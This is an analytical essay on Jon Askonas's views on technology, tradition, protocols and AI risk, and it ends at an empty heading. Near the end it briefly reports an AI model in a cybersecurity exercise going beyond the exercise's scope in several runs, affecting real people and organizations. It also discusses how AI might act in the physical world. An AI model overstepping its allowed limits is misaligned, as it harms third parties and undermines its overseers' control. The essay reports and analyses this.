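# Jon Askonas on technology, AI and political order

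## Who Askonas is, and why he says technology defeated conservatism

Jon Askonas is a political scientist who writes about technology and political order, mostly for conservative magazines. He is an assistant professor of politics at the Catholic University of America in Washington and a former senior fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. His academic research is about the military. The Foundation for American Innovation's profile *Jon Askonas* (2025) lists two books in progress: *A Muse of Fire*, on why the US military forgets what it learns in war, and *The Shot in the Dark*, a history of the Asymmetric Warfare Group, a unit that helped the Army adapt to counterinsurgency after 2001. Like his essays on tradition, *A Muse of Fire* deals with knowledge that disappears once the conditions that called for it have gone.

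According to the same profile, he is on leave from the university and "currently serves" on the Policy Planning Staff, the office that does long-range thinking for the US secretary of state. The profile gives no date for the appointment. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* still listed him among its authors as a fellow of the Foundation at the end of January 2025, so he presumably joined the staff after that. It is less certain whether he still holds the post in December 2026.

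Much of his recent writing concerns AI, and a few terms recur in it. A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text. It answers questions, writes and increasingly acts through software. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published these numbers, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Askonas usually calls such models "open source". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI safety covers both research and policy meant to prevent harm from AI. Askonas distinguishes the technical research from the political programme and opposes only the latter.

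### The argument

Askonas's "Why Conservatism Failed", published in Compact magazine in October 2022, drew replies from across the American right. In it, he tries to explain why a movement that existed to defend tradition has so little of it left to defend. He thinks ideas hardly mattered, whereas the familiar explanation is that the left won a battle of ideas.

Askonas starts with how traditions survive. By tradition he means practices and beliefs that people hand down through a way of life, and he thinks they depend heavily on that way of life. People learn what makes a good farmer or violinist by working alongside others who farm or play, and the world around them rewards them for doing it well. Farmers, for example, have to be careful to get a crop and stay in business. People spend years mastering a craft only if they expect it to still exist, and to pay, when they have finished. A virtue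 therefore depends on these rewards as well as on people's ideas, and it is in trouble once the rewards stop.

New technology can end a traditional practice by making it pointless, reducing its rewards, or letting careless people do as well as careful ones. Askonas takes this part of the argument from Karl Marx. Ruling classes before capitalism held back invention because their position depended on things staying as they were. The pursuit of profit removed that restraint, and ways of life now change faster than traditions can adapt.

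Conservatives, meanwhile, defended the traditions and welcomed the technology. Askonas calls "tradition" a "usefully empty category" for the modern movement. It meant scripture to religious conservatives, the Constitution to anti-Communists and markets to libertarians, and the coalition held together because its members didn't press each other on what it meant. They denounced revolutionaries while accepting whatever the market and the defence research budget produced. Yet Askonas thinks the contraceptive pill and the two-income trap, in which a family needs two salaries to live as it once did on one, changed the household more than any communist party did. He argues that conservatives lost the culture because "they lost the economy".

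Askonas's slogan is that "a technological society can have no traditions," but what he describes supports a weaker claim. He writes in the same essay that traditions will fade if nobody regenerates the institutions that look after them and if nobody takes up their practices. Most of the good objections concern the difference between the slogan and this conditional claim.

### The farmer and the fertilizer

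Askonas develops his argument through one example, fertilizer. For millennia, farmers kept their soil fertile by rotating crops and keeping animals. This required thrift, self-reliance and close attention to a particular piece of land, and these habits spread into holidays, contracts, banking and schooling. During the Second World War, the United States invested heavily in plants that made ammonium nitrate for explosives. After the war, the plants made it for fertilizer instead, the price collapsed, and farmers bought it to raise their yields.

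The next step carries the argument. Bigger harvests everywhere pushed crop prices down, and farmers who had not switched went bankrupt. Some invented figures show why refusing was hardly an option:

- A farmer grows 100 bushels at a cost of $150, sells them at $2 each and clears $50.
- His neighbour buys fertilizer, spends $170, grows 160 bushels and, while the price holds, clears $150.
- Once everyone has done the same, the price falls to, say, $1.40. The neighbour now clears $54, roughly what both men made at the start. The farmer who kept to the old rotation loses $10, however virtuous he is.

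Crop rotation had lost its purpose, so farms switched to growing only the most profitable crop. Farmers now needed to know how to manage soil, water and chemicals, which required formal education, and the dangers of the chemicals led to regulations and licences. Children were less useful around machinery and toxic compounds. Farmers had fewer children, and more of those children left to work elsewhere. With fewer young people to hire at harvest time, farms needed cheap seasonal labour, which Askonas connects to mass low-skill immigration.

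The later links are weaker than the early ones. Askonas himself says that industrialization and urbanization worked alongside the fertilizer. The timing of the last link is also a problem, because Washington began bringing in Mexican farm workers under the Bracero program in 1942, while the plants were still making explosives. The example is good evidence that competition can force a technology on people who would rather do without it, but much weaker evidence that one technology remade rural America.

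### What the critics said

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs criticized the essay in *absolutizing and abstraction, conservation and piety*. Askonas had written that conservatives can no longer conserve and must build, and had recommended the path of "the guerrilla, the upstart, the nomad". Jacobs found the essay too vague to act on, and could not work out what a university professor was supposed to do. He saw in it a wider habit of following an undefined alarm with an undefined response. He also rejected the claim that conservatives can no longer conserve. To conserve is to keep something in good repair and pass it on, and Jacobs had spent his adult life doing that with his son, with old books and with hymns. Another of his examples was the crab and okra soup that enslaved Africans made in America, partly out of food traditions they had kept. He argued that if they could conserve under those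 conditions, we can too.

Askonas answered in *Piety, Technology, and Tradition* (2023), which the Foundation for American Innovation also posted. He partly conceded the charge of vagueness, explaining that Compact had run only half of his draft. On conserving, he distinguished what a parent hands down from the world in which the child receives it. Front Porch Republic's *The Commons, Alfalfa, and Oats* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he writes that he can give his son his faith, but not a world without instant pornography; his favourite books, but not a country that reads; and a love of English choral music, but not a local church with a choir worthy of it. The choir is the best of these examples because it needs other people, while a person can love the music alone.

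In *absolutizing (slight return)*, Jacobs quotes Askonas's argument that tradition still looks strong in some places because the most faithful gather there, which hides the decline everywhere else. Jacobs thinks this concedes that tradition survives, since "decreasing" does not mean "over", and if tradition thrives anywhere, the sensible question is how to share it. He also rejects Askonas's distinction between traditions that grow organically and those that people revive on purpose, such as classical schooling. Jacobs argues that every tradition takes work to acquire, and that it is a Romantic mistake to believe real ones come unselfconsciously.

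Jacobs is right about the wording, because Askonas can't say both that tradition has ended and that it survives in pockets. The weaker claim, that tradition survives only in pockets, still matters for a political movement, which needs more than the few households that succeed despite the pressures against them. Whether those households are becoming rarer is an empirical question. In the Compact essay, Askonas answers it by listing declining institutions, from churches and local newspapers to the Boy Scouts, but he gives no figures.

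*The Death of Conservatism Is Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the Acton Institute's magazine Religion & Liberty by a founding editor of The New Atlantis, where Askonas publishes much of his work, disputes a different premise, that conservatives never reckoned with technology. It gives many counterexamples. Russell Kirk was already describing a conservative rout by industrialism, among other forces, in the 1950s. Leon Kass and Edmund Pellegrino took part in the fights over cloning and embryo research and, according to the essay, helped forestall abuses. Parents in the group Wait Until 8th agree to delay giving their children smartphones. Roger Scruton, whom Askonas names among the defenders of tradition, owned a farm and started an apple festival to support neighboring farms.

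The bioethics case counts most against Askonas's argument, because there conservatives opposed particular technologies and apparently had some effect. The apple festival counts against it much less. On a podcast he accused conservatives of combining the practices that destroy a tradition with a "sickly veneer of the way things used to be", and a festival in a district where people now eat avocados all winter could be described that way.

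The Acton critic also asked who would run the "serious program of technological development" that Askonas calls for, noted that Mao and Castro were guerrillas, and concluded that the country closest to his vision is China. This reads a lot into Askonas's mention of guerrillas, but the question of who decides is fair, and the Compact essay has no usable answer beyond "human beings living according to their natures". Askonas later took up the question in his work on protocols (shared technical standards) and on the rival elites who govern through regulation and through code.

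Kirsten Sanders, a theologian writing in Mere Orthodoxy, was more sympathetic to Askonas's diagnosis than to his cure. She compared him with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern people use moral language as fragments of traditions they have lost, and who hoped for small communities under a new St Benedict. Sanders questioned why anyone should expect technology to restore the traditions it had taken apart. She wrote that if the new Benedict turned out to be Elon Musk, it would be time to withdraw to the desert. Two years after the Compact essay, Askonas published an article in The Wall Street Journal on how to free Musk's company SpaceX from federal red tape.

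### Is this determinism?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. Askonas accepts something like the second claim, and thinks it is an illusion that one can change a society's material form without changing its ends. But he rejects the first. Rulers before capitalism restrained invention, and he wants people today to "channel innovation" towards a good life and restrain it where it destroys. In his own example, too, a government rather than the market built the explosives plants.

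American Reformer's *Three Priorities for the Right* offers a friendly reading along these lines, in which Askonas's argument does not require anyone to smash machines. The car helped break up the parish system and left churches competing for worshippers, but the printing press was indispensable to Luther's Reformation. Barthold, in *Conservatism Lives*, reports a blunter objection, that technology is a tool and can serve tradition as well as anything else, for instance by improving record-keeping. He then admits that he had not fully represented Askonas's point. Askonas could grant the objection without weakening his argument much, because recording how to rotate crops does not keep farmers rotating them.

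Groups that choose their technologies together are a harder test. Leah Libresco Sargeant, in Mere Orthodoxy's *Too Large for One Life*, describes families in her neighbourhood who took a "Postman's Pledge", named after the media critic Neil Postman, to keep their children off smartphones and social media and to limit their own electronics. Amish congregations have made such choices for generations, one machine at a time, and their numbers keep growing. Both groups live in a technological society and have traditions, so the slogan is false. But the mechanism Askonas describes still holds, because together they keep their traditions by governing the material conditions of daily life, which is what he thinks it takes.

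A phone pledge gets easier to keep with every family that joins, since a child without a phone mostly needs other children without phones. Twenty households might be enough. A similar pledge probably wouldn't work for farmers. If twenty of them refused fertilizer, the price of wheat wouldn't change, so they would need a subsidy, a law, or customers willing to pay extra. Askonas's case is strongest for choices that only work if everyone in a national market makes them.

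### Why he also wants more invention

Despite these views, Askonas wants more invention. In *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (2023), a review essay for American Affairs, he discusses the claim that progress outside computing has slowed. Vaclav Smil, whose book he was reviewing, regards the slowdown as normal. *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, summarizes Smil's position as being that the leaps of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were the anomaly and that people now expect too much of fusion, self-driving cars and AI. His judgment on AI already looks wrong. The investor Peter Thiel instead blames society for the slowdown, citing bureaucratic science, regulation and the decline of meritocracy. Askonas sides with Thiel, as his title indicates.

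The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. In the Compact essay, Askonas objects to digital technology largely because it imitates. He says algorithms learn from past culture and reproduce it, and remove the early stages through which beginners become masters. Popular music, after a century of new forms from jazz to electronica, now produces strangely few. Thiel's camp similarly complains that digital simulation has substituted for real advances. So Askonas can hold that society has had too much of one sort of technology and too little of another, and that people could have chosen differently.

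Askonas adds fear to the explanation in *Building a Future in the Face of the Apocalypse* (2024), an essay for Comment. Since the atom bomb, he writes, one technological doomsday has followed another: the population bomb, peak oil, the ozone layer, Chernobyl, Y2K, runaway nanotechnology. He argues that they share a sense that humanity no longer controls its tools, and that this sense paralyses people. It is an odd list to draw one lesson from, because the cases turned out so differently. Chernobyl was a real disaster, the predicted population crisis never came, and governments dealt with the damage to the ozone layer by banning the chemicals responsible.

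In the Compact essay, Askonas describes what people should build mostly through metaphors about soil. Where the topsoil of tradition is thin, he says, people should conserve it; where it has gone, they should revive an old variety, bring in a foreign one, or try hydroponics. He comes closer to policy in two texts from January 2025. *Technology for the American Family* (Askonas and Toscano, 2025), an essay for National Affairs, begins with the breakdown of the family and observes that social conservatives reflexively blame culture and the economy for it. Later that month the two men and several co-authors issued a manifesto, the Institute for Family Studies' *A Future for the Family* (2025). They argue that present technologies grew out of military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes, with no regard for families. The explosives plants are an example. The results the manifesto lists include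 weaker parental authority, the sale of children's data and the outsourcing of jobs that once supported working-class marriages.

They propose to welcome innovation, oppose the deployment of technologies that undermine human goods, and make the family "a primary constituency of technological advancement". Their goal is a "re-functionalized household", presumably one that again has its own work to do, as the farm household did before fertilizer. Taken with their complaints, this suggests limits on what companies may do with children's data and support for tools that let parents earn a living at home. But these aims are so general that they serve more as a standard for judging policies than as policies themselves, and they don't specify which products to forbid or who would forbid them.

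The fertilizer story also raises a problem for the programme. The people who converted the explosives plants were building something useful, and it made food cheaper. As far as Askonas tells it, none of them meant to shrink the farm family. Anyone who now sets out to build for families would have to foresee a similar chain of effects five or six steps ahead.

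## How power works through protocols, and what language models change

Askonas answers the question of who decides most fully in "Reality: A Post-Mortem", a series of essays he began in 2022 for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. He tries to explain there why Americans no longer share a picture of the world. In the introduction, *What Happened to Consensus Reality?*, he argues that powerful institutions produced the shared picture of the postwar decades, that it was breaking up before social media, and that attempts to restore it by force, such as a proposal for a federal "reality czar", will fail.

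The next four essays in Askonas's *New Atlantis* series each add a cause. Broadcasters that depended on mass advertising converged on one story, or a few. Online, he argues in *Reality Is Just a Game Now*, people behave like players in a scavenger hunt and win status by finding clues that fit their own group's story. In *How Stewart Made Tucker*, he blames the comedian Jon Stewart's dream of journalism without spin for some of what followed. The fourth essay is about facts, which got their authority from public procedures that anyone could repeat. Computers now produce so many facts that people can find support for almost any story. The fifth is about state secrecy. Washington classifies an estimated 50 million documents a year and cannot keep them all secret, so old abuses keep coming out and reducing trust.

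In the sixth essay, *The New Control Society*, Askonas (2025) takes up nearly the opposite question of why so much looks the same if everyone has gone their own way. Upscale coffee shops in Sydney, Riyadh and Cleveland have the same hanging bulbs and reclaimed wood, and most new cars are white, gray or black. He never quite reconciles this essay with the earlier ones, but they are compatible, because people can believe opposite things about an election while reading about it in the same format on the same few apps. He ends by promising a seventh essay, but The New Atlantis still listed only six in 2026.

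### From Hayek to the control society

Askonas explains the sameness through protocols, the shared standards that let separate people, firms or machines work together without a central planner.

Askonas starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because planners can't gather the knowledge they need, however much computing power they have. A shopkeeper knows what his customers would accept as a substitute, and a manufacturer knows what a part costs to make. This knowledge changes constantly, and nobody could write it all down and send it to a planning office. Markets work because no one in them needs to know everything, which for Askonas makes the market a network.

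Computing in the 1960s was more like the planning office. Users at terminals shared a mainframe, a central machine that filled a room, and anything they attached to it had to be compatible with it. ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet, let different kinds of computer exchange data as long as they followed the same published rules. Its engineers called these rules protocols, a word they borrowed from diplomacy and etiquette. Anyone who followed them could join without asking permission, and if one machine went offline, the network sent data around it.

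Around 2002, Jeff Bezos gave Amazon the same design. As the former Amazon engineer Steve Yegge remembered it, Bezos ordered all teams to communicate only through service interfaces, which accept a defined set of inputs and return a defined set of outputs. Teams could no longer access each other's databases directly. Askonas compares this to a restaurant in which the cook buys raw meat from the refrigerator and pays the griddle for a cooked patty. This would be insane in one kitchen, but across thousands it lets the business replace or expand any station without breaking the others. Bezos also required that outsiders be able to use every interface, so Amazon could sell its spare capacity, as its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, does with servers.

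Askonas finds the same pattern in world trade. Following the historian Quinn Slobodian, he thinks neoliberalism, the turn to freer markets from the 1970s on, mostly created new instruments of government, though people usually describe it as government stepping back. The jumble of local rules and paperwork had been a bigger barrier to trade than tariffs. International bodies reduced it by agreeing on the size of shipping containers, codes for goods and a format for company accounts. Power moved from legislatures to the people who write such standards.

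Askonas takes his political conclusion from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Older societies disciplined people by enclosing them in schools, factories, barracks and prisons. In what Deleuze called a society of control, people move about freely while computers track them and keep offering them things, so power works by attraction and feels like choice. Askonas adds that thousands of firms that share standards can gather enough data to make everyone the right offer, which no central office could do.

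### The fountain pen

Askonas illustrates this with his purchase of a fountain pen. While watching *Poirot*, he notices the detective's pen and looks it up on Google. A popular Reddit post leads him to an online shop, where Meta's tracking code, the Meta Pixel, records his interest. Instagram, which Meta owns, starts showing him pens. He follows a few people who post about them, sees one he loves, and buys it, giving the shop his email address for a discount. After that, he sees even more pens. Nobody planned this. The Reddit users like pens, the shop wants a sale, and Meta wants to sell advertising. He could have stopped at any point, so he holds himself responsible for the result.

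The story explains steering well and sameness rather badly. The system that sends Askonas pens sends his neighbour fishing rods, and a hobby as small as fountain pens probably does better online than it did in most towns. Sameness needs a further step, in which everyone can measure what is popular and competitors copy it. Some invented figures show how that could happen:

- Two equally good pens go on sale, one red and one blue. By luck, 55 of the first 100 buyers pick red.
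- Advertising software responds by showing the red pen to 80 of the next 100 shoppers and the blue pen to 20. Half of each group buy the pen they see. The other 50 shoppers compare both pens and split evenly. Red sells 65 and blue 35.
- The maker of the blue pen looks at the sales figures and switches to red.

Every buyer chose freely, and the shop now sells only one kind of pen. Some of Askonas's real cases work the same way. Basketball teams all study the same statistics, and the 200 most common shot locations, which once covered much of the court, now form a ring at the three-point line and a cluster near the hoop. After TikTok's feed succeeded, its rivals copied it.

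Another of his cases, a 1990s project by the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, is weaker. They polled people in several countries about their ideal painting and painted the results, which were mostly bluish landscapes with a few people and animals. The likeness between countries is interesting, but averaging by itself removes the differences among a thousand people's tastes. The artists also did this before most people were online, so the project can't show what networks do to taste.

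### Does no one decide?

Askonas writes that in the protocol society "no one decides" and "no one is in charge." He borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which people hand a decision to a policy or computer system so that no human appears responsible. He expects protocols to create these sinks automatically, because nobody has the job of looking after the whole system. For example, high demand on a Friday night should bring out more ride-share drivers, but if it doesn't, there is no one to blame. He thinks this also feeds conspiracy theories, because people sense power they can't see and credit Bill Gates or George Soros with decisions that countless grant-writers, consultants and tax lawyers made.

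Yet his own essay describes many people making decisions. He grants that whoever designs a protocol creates winners and losers, that most online mobs are "not truly leaderless", and that people gain power if they can change a process or make exceptions to it. Platforms can ban users, block payments and censor posts. States can use chokepoints, the parts of a network that others can't easily do without. The US government has used its influence over the SWIFT banking network against Russia and its hold on chip technology against China, a practice that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence". Askonas regards such interventions as "rare and ineffectual", because people find ways around them.

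The fountain pen example suggests otherwise. Google runs the search engine, Reddit runs the forum, and Meta runs both the tracking code and Instagram. Open protocols connect these services, but the services are private, and each owner decides how to rank what people see. Those decisions apply continuously and can be very effective. In 2021, Apple changed the iPhone's software so that apps had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta told investors that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Bezos's order is an even clearer example: Amazon became decentralized because he commanded it. Governments also backed some of the trade standards. The European Union, for example, made the international accounting rules compulsory for listed companies from 2005.

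So people do decide the rules, but "no one decides" is closer to true of the results. Meta's managers chose to imitate TikTok, but they'd have lost users if they hadn't, and nobody at either company chose the overall effect on how people spend their evenings. Their position was much like that of the farmers who bought fertilizer. The distinction between rules and results matters for policy because a ranking system has an owner whom legislators can summon and courts can fine. If all the power lay in open standards, a government would have no one to hold responsible.

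### The two elites and their machines

Askonas expects the most important political conflict of the future to be between a managerial elite that works through regulation and a technological elite that works through code. He thinks large language models make a clash inevitable because they give each group what it wants.

Language models let managers enforce rules on a scale that was impossible before. No agency employs enough people to read every post or loan application, but a model with carefully written instructions could apply a rule to all of them. Askonas adds that if AI regulation left only one or a few companies making the underlying models, it would rebuild the internet on the pattern of the mainframe, with everyone else at the terminals.

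Language models remove a bottleneck for the technological elite. Connecting two protocols used to require a programmer to study both and write code to translate between them. Many web protocols use plain text because that made them easier for people to work with. Language models handle text, so they can translate between protocols themselves or invent a new one on the spot. That leaves the managers' rules as the only obstacle, and AI might automate much of the managers' work too. Askonas includes mock examples of protocols throughout the essay, such as a "citizen protocol" that lists a voter's causes, news sources and method of acquiring opinions.

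The Model Context Protocol is a good test of this forecast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024, shortly before Askonas's essay came out. It gives programs a standard way to describe their data and tools to AI systems. Connecting 10 AI applications to 20 services could take 200 separate pieces of code without the protocol, but takes only 30 with it, because each application and each service needs to support the standard only once. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic transferred the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This gives Askonas a strong example of an open standard that rivals adopt because everyone else is adopting it.

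The companies involved fit Askonas's two elites less well because they hold both kinds of power. They write code and standards, and they also govern their models much as managers would, with usage policies, safety tests and lists of countries they won't serve. A coding tool can follow every open standard and still lose access to a model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. So far, these companies have fought one another at least as hard as they have fought regulators.

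OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field mainly because the strongest models take enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity to build. They reached that position without the licensing regime that Askonas feared would keep competitors out. Regulation could still entrench them, but avoiding it wouldn't end the concentration. Open-weight models are better evidence for Askonas's side, because their developers can't switch off a copy that someone else is running.

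### Do language models make people's work more alike?

If millions of people consult a few models, their work might converge because they get suggestions from the same source, a cause missing from the fountain-pen story. Dong and Yakura's *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested this with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors on set topics, such as their most boring class. Some worked alone. Others first saw five suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. The rest thought of their own metaphor and got AI help only with the sentence explaining it.

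The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it came to the average of the others on that topic. Higher figures mean that the metaphors were more alike:

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI helps only with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

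AI suggestions made both groups' metaphors more alike, and the gap between the groups became too small to distinguish from chance. Help with the explanations made no clear difference to the metaphors, but this offers limited reassurance because the AI never touched the metaphors in that condition. When the researchers measured metaphors and explanations together, the work of writers who received this help was also more alike than that of writers who worked alone.

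The study also shows why people might accept the suggestions anyway. Another 351 people, who didn't know which writers had used AI, rated the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100. AI suggestions raised the scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points. Scores for novelty and surprise rose by almost five points for native speakers, with no clear gain for non-native speakers, and the weaker metaphors gained most. Each writer does a little better by taking the suggestion, but the collection as a whole becomes less varied. This is very close to the mechanism Askonas describes, although a finding about short metaphors may not hold for a whole culture.

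Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar effect on opinions. They asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. The 28 who used it lightly or not at all for the writing produced essays similar to those of people without access. The heavy users' essays clustered together, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with weak opinions may have used it more.

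A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction. The models still changed the essays substantially when the researchers asked them only to correct grammar.

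Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same request will look alike anyway. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold Jiang's team used, and nobody had measured how alike human answers would be. But Jiang's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

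These results support Askonas on sameness and on incentives, but the sameness has a different cause. Writers who take ideas from GPT-4o are drawing on a shared central machine, much as people at terminals did in 1965. The convergence requires only that many people use the same machine or similar ones, whether or not open protocols connect them to it.

### Loyalty and self-limitation

Askonas closes by calling for a political science of protocols, like the political science of management that the industrial age produced. It would find ways for people to leave a malfunctioning system or protest against it, and would embed protocols in communities that can hold someone accountable. For individuals, he recommends irrational attachment, cultivated ignorance and stubborn loyalty, because people who always respond rationally to incentives end up going wherever the swarm goes. He compares loyalty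 to a place or community to a romance, which becomes something more once both partners refuse to look for someone better. He still wants people to master the new tools, but to keep some of what they love out of the tools' reach.

Judging roughly from the metaphor experiment, a writer who insisted on thinking of her own metaphor gave up at most a few points out of 100. That doesn't matter to a hobbyist, but it could matter to someone competing for work with people who take the suggestions. Dong and Yakura therefore direct their advice to organizations, which they say should leave the first idea to humans and reward original contributions over efficient ones.

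## Why he doubts that AI will destroy or replace humanity

Askonas expects language models to set rival elites against each other, but he doubts that AI will wipe people out or make them obsolete. He gives his reasons mainly in *Common Sense on AI*, an essay he wrote for *American Affairs* in May 2023 with Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation. That spring, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training large models. Askonas added to the argument on 16 December 2024 in an interview with journalist Timothy B. Lee and policy researcher Dean Ball, which Lee published as *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*.

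Askonas and Hammond don't dismiss the risks. They sort them into three families:

- Misuse. Criminals had already cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping and demand money from a family. Askonas and Hammond expect more disinformation, new ways of hacking and perhaps autonomous weapons.
- Unintended consequences. Models have discriminated in hiring, lending and criminal justice, driving software has failed on the road, and chatbots have made mental illness worse, sometimes fatally.
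- Runaway growth in capability. AI learns to build better AI than people can, its successors do the same, and each generation drifts further from what people intended. Humans end up where other animals are now.

They are most doubtful about runaway growth, the main fear behind the open letter. But they think even doubters should worry about the people pursuing it, who in their view have a quasi-religious commitment to superintelligent machines. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called building AI that exceeds human intelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and Google's Sundar Pichai had called AI more profound than fire. Utopian projects have often gone badly wrong, and this one had tens of billions of dollars a year and fierce competition behind it. In the 2024 interview, Askonas cited Hammond's view that the decision to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly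 AI that can do whatever a human mind can, is always religious or philosophical. He added that no practical task requires AGI.

This worry applies even if the builders fail, because people who believe they are making history may cut corners with much weaker systems. But faith may not be needed to explain the race. In Askonas's own story about fertilizer, farmers without any grand vision adopted it because their neighbours had.

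### The arithmetic of tail risks

Askonas and Hammond begin with tail risks, meaning very unlikely events with enormous costs. People usually weigh such events by their expected cost, which is the cost multiplied by the probability. Askonas and Hammond write that, by this measure, "anything that makes them marginally less likely makes them massively less costly". If so, a modest reason for doubt would remove most of the case for expensive precautions.

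The arithmetic doesn't work like that. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive:

| Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.9% | 72 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 |

Expected deaths fall in proportion to the probability, so lowering it from 1% to 0.9% removes only a tenth of them. Reducing them from 80 million to 800,000 takes a hundredfold cut in the probability, and justifying that would take a very good argument.

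Perhaps Askonas and Hammond instead mean that nobody can measure which estimate is right, 1% or 0.01%. Both sound like "very unlikely", and they are less than one percentage point apart. Askonas and Hammond are right that the weight of a tail risk is "extremely fragile" to such estimates, but this doesn't favour the lower one. Someone who thinks the two equally plausible should use their average, 0.505%, which gives about 40 million expected deaths. That is about half the expected deaths at 1% and fifty times those at 0.01%.

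Askonas and Hammond also take for granted that extinction by AI is a tail risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Researchers may be poor forecasters of something that has never happened, but a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. A full comparison would also count the harm that safety rules do. Even so, they need specific reasons to think the probability is tiny, and they offer two.

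### From software to the physical world

One reason is that AI would have to get out of cyberspace and into "the messy human world". Unlike nuclear technology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which act on matter directly, a language model produces text. Askonas and Hammond complain that existential risk scenarios are vague about how AI would do things like set up a factory for self-assembling nanobots in a world where most critical systems are still manual. They add that nuclear missiles "still run on floppy disks". This claim was out of date, since the US Air Force had replaced the floppy disks in its nuclear command network by 2019, but their point doesn't depend on it.

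In the interview, Askonas gave a philosophical reason for this doubt. He thinks the material world is many orders of magnitude more complex than anything digital, so an AI's success with information is a poor guide to what it could do with physical objects. His example was a forecasting question that, as he remembered it, defined AGI partly by the ability to assemble a particular Ferrari. He thinks AI will never do this, because Ferraris are handbuilt and their tuning depends partly on an expert mechanic's feel for what a Ferrari should be, which nobody has written down.

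He was probably thinking of a question on the forasting site Metaculus about a much easier task, in which a robot follows instructions to put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. A model kit does come with a rule book. The lack of a rule book is also a weaker obstacle than he suggests, because AI systems learned to tell jokes and recognize faces from examples, without written rules. There may be far fewer usable examples of how a well-tuned car feels, which is a better reason to expect slow progress. But the Ferrari example isn't much of a guide to how dangerous AI could be, because wrecking a car takes much less skill than tuning one.

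Askonas also says that parts of the US military run versions of Windows from 20 years ago, so its problems with automation are too basic for AGI to solve. He observes that the Army's bureaucracy has grown for 40 years and asks whether the extra knowledge workers have made it any faster. These are good reasons to doubt that a brilliant machine would quickly transform a large institution, but they are less reassuring about a machine that attacks one. An old computer is hard to reach if it isn't connected to a network, but if it is, it may be easier to break into than a new one because its maker no longer fixes the flaws.

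AI has meanwhile improved very quickly at digital work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort.

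By Anthropic's figure, AI can do about two in five of these freelance projects to a professional standard. As Ball remarked in the interview, a system that can do 85% of a knowledge worker's job would automate a great deal but would still be very different from one that can do all of it. The index can't settle Askonas's claim about the physical world, even if the score rises next year, because freelancers do all of this work at a computer.

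Askonas and Hammond's own list of misuses is more of a problem for that claim. The fake kidnapping needed only a voice on the phone and a relative who might pay, not a robot. Software can reach the physical world through people, and much of what people depend on is already online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, encountered this by accident when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

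None of that is close to extinction. Askonas's doubt is most convincing about what would happen after a catastrophe, though he doesn't make this argument himself. AI needs chips and electricity, and people make the chips and run the power stations. An AI that killed them would soon stop running too, unless it had first learned to do their work. This dependence gives people some protection, but only against an AI that plans ahead and acts to keep itself running, and only until robots can do the maintenance.

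The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and treats it as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policy measures. Askonas has a similar opinion of the extinction scenarios, but he would probably not be reassured to hear AI called "normal", because he thinks that fertilizer, also a normal technology, took apart a way of life.

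### Does a model that understands people respect their limits?

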